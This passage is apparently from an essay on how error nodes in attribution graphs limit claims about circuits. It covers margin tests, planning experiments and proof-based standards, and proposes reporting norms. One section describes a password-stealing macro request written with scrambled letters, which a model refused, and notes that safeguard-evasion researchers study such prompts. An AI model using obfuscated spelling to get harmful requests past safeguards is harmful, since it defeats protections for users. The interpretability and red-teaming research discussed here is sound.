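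The assumption was harmful because it biased the comparison between roads and farms. Sparsity penalties could similarly bias circuit tracing. In the MIT licence example, the incentive for cross-layer transcoders to take shortcuts may favour the recitation account over the account based on a rule about verb forms. An error of the same size would do less harm if it affected both accounts in the same way. Error nodes give the size and direction of the reconstruction error, but they don't show whether the transcoder's training favoured one of the competing accounts.

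### Which conditions of control hold

For someone who uses the replacement model as a tool and expects to improve it, it is a Galilean idealization. It is only partly controlled:

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers state the distortion | Mostly met | The method's description and the error nodes cover most distortions, but don't identify the edges where the transcoder uses a wrong mechanism. |
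| They can estimate its effect on the conclusion | Partly met | Edges give the reconstruction error's direct effects on one unperturbed prompt, but not the effects of frozen attention or of how the error changes under an intervention. |
| Reducing it brings the model closer to its target | Not shown | Larger dictionaries reconstruct better, but don't consistently find more reproducible features or react more like the original. |
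| They know the range in which the model holds | Partly met | Each local replacement model applies to one prompt, and its predictions get worse over later layers. No general rule says how large an intervention it can handle. |

McMullin's argument depends on the condition about reduction. Researchers could begin to test that condition with Gemma-2-2B, for which circuit-tracer offers both kinds of transcoder. They could trace the Dallas prompt with each kind and with the model's own neurons, then check whether the Texas step appears every time and has a similar effect on the answer.

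## When error nodes defeat an explanation

Researchers use attribution graphs to support several kinds of claim, and an amount of error that ruins one claim may leave another untouched. The graph for the Dallas prompt, for example, could support any of these:

- **Contribution:** the path through the Texas features raises the logit for "Austin".
- **Ranking:** that path raises it more than the shortcut from "Dallas" straight to "Austin" does.
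- **Completeness:** those two paths are the whole story.
- **Origin:** the Texas features are active because of the word "Dallas".

We can't use a replacement score of 0.6 to decide which of these claims to accept, because the score combines the influence of all the error nodes on the output, while each claim depends on error nodes in particular places.

### Where the error has to lie

An edge between two features depends only on those features and the frozen network between them. Error nodes elsewhere don't change it, so a path contributes the same amount whether error nodes supply 5% or 50% of the input to the output node. A claim about a path's contribution is doubtful if the path runs through an error node, because the graph can't show what influenced that node.

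Error nodes after the start of the path can also undermine the claim, because in the original model they may change along with the first feature on the path. Suppose switching that feature off lowers the logit by 3.0 along the path but also changes the later errors, which raises it by 3.0. The feature then has no net effect on the logit, and only an intervention on the original model would reveal this.

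A ranking claim also depends on error nodes that feed the output or either path, because these nodes may hold part of one path's contribution. If the dictionary lacks a feature that belongs to the shortcut, that feature's effect ends up in an error node and the shortcut looks weaker than it is.

Any error node that influences the output counts against a claim that an explanation is complete, wherever the node is in the graph. So do pruned features and features that the researcher left out of the diagram. Despite its name, the completeness score is a poorer test of this claim than the replacement score, and even a high replacement score does not account for frozen attention.

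An origin claim is about the input to one feature, so error nodes can undermine it only if they feed that feature, either directly or through the steps between it and its supposed cause. Error that enters the output after the feature has fired does not affect the claim. A graph could therefore have little error overall and still fail to explain why a particular feature was active.

### A margin test for rankings

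The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a model prefers one answer to another, and the graph splits the difference between their logits like this:

| Source | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Path 1 | +3.0 |
| Path 2 | +0.5 |
| Error node A | +1.5 |
| Error node B | −0.5 |
| Total | +4.5 |

A researcher can get such figures from a real graph by subtracting a source's edge into one output node from its edge into the other. The subtraction removes any effect that raises both answers equally. We assume for now that no error enters either path before the output.

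The graph supports the claim that path 1 contributes, but not the claim that the explanation is complete, because error nodes supply 2.0 of the 5.5 in total absolute contributions, or 36%. Their net contribution is +1.0, or 22% of the net total, so reporting only the net figure would make the explanation look more complete than it is.

Without the two error nodes, the difference would still be 3.5, so the model would favour the same answer at odds of about 33 to 1 instead of 90 to 1. This supports the narrower claim that the named paths are enough to produce the preference, even though the error nodes also contributed to it.

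To test the ranking, imagine that each error node really belongs to one of the two paths. The worst case for path 1 is that error node A belongs to path 2 and error node B to path 1. Path 2 would then contribute 2.0 and path 1 would contribute 2.5, so path 1 would still be ahead. Reassigning error nodes in this way can close the gap by at most their gross total, so the ranking survives if

$$c_1 - c_2 > \sum_i |d_i|$$

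where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the contributions of the two paths and $d_i$ are those of the error nodes. Here the gap is 2.5 and the gross error is 2.0. If error node A contributed +2.5 instead, the gross error would be 3.0 and the ranking would fail the test. In the worst case, path 2 would contribute 3.0 and path 1 only 2.5.

The test must also cover error that enters earlier in a path. Suppose the last feature on path 1 gets 40% of its input from error nodes. If we divide the credit in proportion, only 1.8 of the 3.0 traces back along the path, and the other 1.2 counts as error. The gap to path 2 shrinks to 1.3 and the gross error grows to 3.2, so the ranking of the whole paths fails the test, even though no edge into the output has changed.

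Even a ranking that passes isn't certain, because a single error edge may be the sum of large effects with opposite signs. Error node A's +1.5 could consist of +6.0 that belongs to path 2 and −4.5 that belongs to path 1. Path 2 would then contribute 6.5 and path 1 would contribute −1.5, with the total unchanged. This could happen if the transcoder replaced a feature that the MLP used with one that it didn't. The error would then contain the missing feature minus the wrong one.

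The graph records only the 1.5, so it doesn't strictly bound how far off the ranking could be. Neither does the length of the error vector, because opposing parts can cancel within the vector. A ranking that fails the margin test needs support from outside the graph, while one that passes is a reasonable hypothesis that a researcher can test by suppressing each path in the original model.

### A refusal with no visible origin

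Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which error nodes hide most of the computation. The prompt asks for an office macro that finds and steals passwords, but with erratic capitals and some letters scrambled, so that "exfiltrates" becomes "EtEIaFTxLRS". The model refuses. In the graph, features related to refusal are active where the model's reply begins, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal features to their origin.

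This defeats any claim about how the refusal started. The model may have unscrambled the words and recognized a request for malware. Or it may have reacted to "macro" and a half-readable "passwords", or to the strange spelling itself. Nothing in the graph supports one of these explanations over the others. A claim about the end of the process could still be true and testable, such as the claim that the refusal features make a refusal more likely.

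Ameisen and colleagues don't find the failure surprising, since the prompt is far from typical text and the transcoder is likely to predict the model's activity poorly there. But people who study attempts to get around a model's safeguards are interested in such prompts. If reconstruction tends to fail on unusual inputs, a good average score on ordinary text gives them little reason to trust explanations of the prompts they study.

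A researcher could correct one scrambled word in the request at a time and measure the refusal features in the original model. This would show which words matter, even though the steps between them and the refusal would stay hidden. Tracing the same request in normal spelling would be less informative, because the model might recognize that version by a different route.

### Claims that rest on interventions

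The error share matters less when researchers test a claim directly in the original model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* examines whether Qwen-3 language models choose a word before reaching its position in the text, and sets two conditions for calling this planning. The first, forward planning, is that the model has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to write that word later than the next token. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write a context that the word will fit.

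The backward condition excludes some cases that only look like planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas". But it can predict "is" without knowing the capital, so the representation probably isn't shaping the words that lead up to "Austin".

In one task, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" and must write "an" before it can write "accountant". The researchers found accountant features in Qwen-3 14B that activate features for saying "an". These planning features carry only a small share of the influence between input and output, so they don't fully explain the output. The researchers suggest that much of the remaining influence comes from features that promote an article, whether "a" or "an".

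The interventions nevertheless support the claim that the planning features contribute. Setting them to zero hurt performance on prompts that need "an". When a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, but multiplying random features did not help. When the researchers froze all the other features, the effects were much weaker. The planning features therefore work partly through later features, which is the kind of indirect effect that a graph can misrepresent.

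The study also tests planning over a longer distance, using 985 first lines for rhyming couplets. In graphs for the larger models, features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line influence the last word of the second. Other features seem to make the model attend back to the first line as the second nears its end. The researchers tested that step separately because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed and so can't show it.

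To test forward planning, researchers multiplied the original rhyme features by −3 and added those from another couplet at seven times their usual activation. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% when matching vowels counted as a rhyme. Without any intervention, the 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme only about 60% of the time. These results are good evidence that the features help determine the rhyme.

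The researchers found little evidence of backward planning. They took second lines written with and without the intervention, removed the last word of each, and steered the model towards the new rhyme again. The model produced that rhyme about equally often after both kinds of line. If it had adapted the steered lines to the new rhyme, it should have produced the rhyme more often after those lines. The larger models showed some planning for short phrases such as "in the night", and earlier work had found longer-range planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

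Error nodes are a greater problem for the negative result than for the positive one. When researchers steer the original model, the measured effect includes whatever passes through the parts that the transcoders missed. A change of rhyme therefore supports the forward claim even if the graph has a lot of error. But the researchers could steer only features that were in the dictionary and that their search rule selected, and they describe the rule's coverage as moderate. A plan that the transcoders didn't represent would lie in the error nodes, and the experiment could have missed it. The claim that the model doesn't plan backwards is therefore like a completeness claim, and the researchers are right to say only that their results suggest a lack of strong backward planning.

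The capital-swapping experiments by Birardi and Paulo, described earlier, also show that a contribution claim can hold even when the replacement score is low. Features grouped by hand changed most of the answers to Austin, while random features, matched to the automatic groups by number and layer, changed none. Attention patterns could change during these interventions, so the frozen edges didn't guarantee the outcome.

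### Do black boxes defeat the purpose?

Ameisen and colleagues say they found interesting mechanisms despite the error nodes, but stress that their circuits describe only part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues are more pessimistic. They write that in many cases error nodes are "simply too prevalent" and prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits, though they don't say how many. A stricter objection, mentioned earlier, is that black-box nodes undermine the purpose of looking for interpretable circuits.

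These positions are largely compatible because they apply to different claims. Anthropic's researchers mostly claim that the mechanisms they describe contribute to an output, and they then tested those claims with interventions. Error nodes that block tracing defeat claims about origins. The objection to black boxes is strongest against claims that an explanation is complete.

Researchers still disagree about what circuits are for. A circuit with a large unexplained remainder can still provide a hypothesis about how the model gets from Dallas to Austin, but it can't assure anyone that the model has no hidden reason for its answer, because that reason may be in the remainder. The objection therefore seems right when the goal is assurance, and researchers can't answer it by intervening on named features.

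We would also need to know how often tracing fails. We can't learn this from published case studies, because researchers naturally present the graphs that worked. Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on cases where attention wasn't central to the computation, and found many others where missing attention made the graphs essentially useless. Counting failures due to error nodes on prompts chosen in advance would show whether the malware prompt is an exception.

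### Proof as a stricter standard

Even a graph without error would cover only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call graphs "execution traces" because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general. Some researchers want explanations with guarantees for a whole set of inputs.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. Running the model on every possible input would give the exact accuracy, but the number of inputs quickly becomes too large. An explanation can shorten the calculation. For example, if the explanation is that a model finds the largest number in a list by attending to it, a program may be able to check this from the weights without going through every list.

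In the general procedure that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, a verifier program receives the model's weights and the explanation, and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. The bound should be close to the true accuracy, and the proof should take little computation. If the explanation is vague or mistaken, the verifier must either check more cases or return a weaker bound. The result therefore measures how accurate and simple the explanation is, and nobody has to decide in advance how much error is acceptable.

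*Compact Proofs* identifies "compounding structureless errors" as the main obstacle. These are discrepancies in which the researchers find no pattern that would shorten the proof. A worst-case proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the harmful direction at once.

This problem is severe in the Dallas graph, which can have 286 error nodes. If each moved a logit difference by 0.05 in a random direction, their combined effect would typically be less than 1, but the worst-case bound would be 14.3. The margin test above has the same problem because it compares the gap between two paths with the gross error, so a ranking can fail the test and still be very likely to be true.

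*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees for typical cases. Such guarantees might suit attribution graphs better. The paper's experiments used transformers with a single attention layer and no MLPs, so the experiments involved nothing like a transcoder's reconstruction error. The proofs also produced no qualitatively new insights into those models.

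*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that circuits in small vision networks remain faithful across continuous ranges of values. It gives separate guarantees for changes to the input and for changes to the values that replace components outside the circuit. By contrast, circuits found by testing samples could become unfaithful under even tiny perturbations.

A similar proof for an attribution graph would show that the answer stays the same whatever values the error vectors take within a stated range. This would support the claim that the named paths are enough to produce the answer much more strongly than a score would. But if the proof concerned the local replacement model, researchers would still have to show that the original model reacts in the same way.

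*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead certifies that a circuit is stable, meaning that it won't change under a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find it. The method repeatedly deletes parts of the data and leaves components undecided when their place in the circuit is uncertain. This addresses the worry that a circuit merely reflects the examples chosen. A stable circuit can still omit most of the computation, and the paper warns that readers may mistake certified explanations for complete ones.

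### What a published graph should report

Most readers will depend on what researchers report about a graph. An experienced person can need about two hours to read one, according to Birardi and Paulo. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time Lindsey and colleagues published their review. Basic information is sometimes missing or inconsistent. For example, some of the definitions mentioned earlier leave out error nodes.

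*DifFRACT* is a useful model for reporting, although it measures something slightly different. For two image-generating models, it gives the share of a target feature's input that each graph leaves out, before and after pruning. It also reports how well the graphs predict the effects of removing features from the original model. These are the medians over 80 graphs for each model:

| Image model | Input left out before pruning | Input left out after pruning | Correlation with measured effects |
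|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 20.3% | 24.3% | 0.64 |
| SD3.5-medium | 42.6% | 41.1% | 0.57 |

Readers need absolute amounts and intervention results alongside the percentages. By percentages alone, the 80 graphs for SD3.5-medium look about twice as incomplete, but the target's total input is below 2 in 45 of them, so a small omission becomes a large percentage. In the other 35, the median percentage left out before pruning is 26.5%. The correlations also differ much less than the percentages do.

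For error nodes, a published graph should come with at least the following:

- the transcoder that the researchers used and how the graph treats its reconstruction error
- the net and gross contributions of error nodes to the logit difference under discussion, in logits as well as percentages
- the same figures for the input of every feature whose origin the explanation claims to give
- the layers and token positions of the largest error nodes
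- the replacement and completeness scores before and after pruning, and the rule for counting pruned or unexplored nodes
- the strength, layers and controls of each intervention, including interventions that failed
- the number of prompts that the researchers tried and the number on which they couldn't trace a circuit

For the worked example, the entry on contributions would fit on one line: path 1 adds 3.0, path 2 adds 0.5, and error nodes add 1.0 net and 2.0 gross. The software already calculates the edges needed for these figures, so reporting the figures takes little extra work. The interventions and the count of failed prompts take more work, but without them a reader can't tell whether a graph is typical or came out well by chance.
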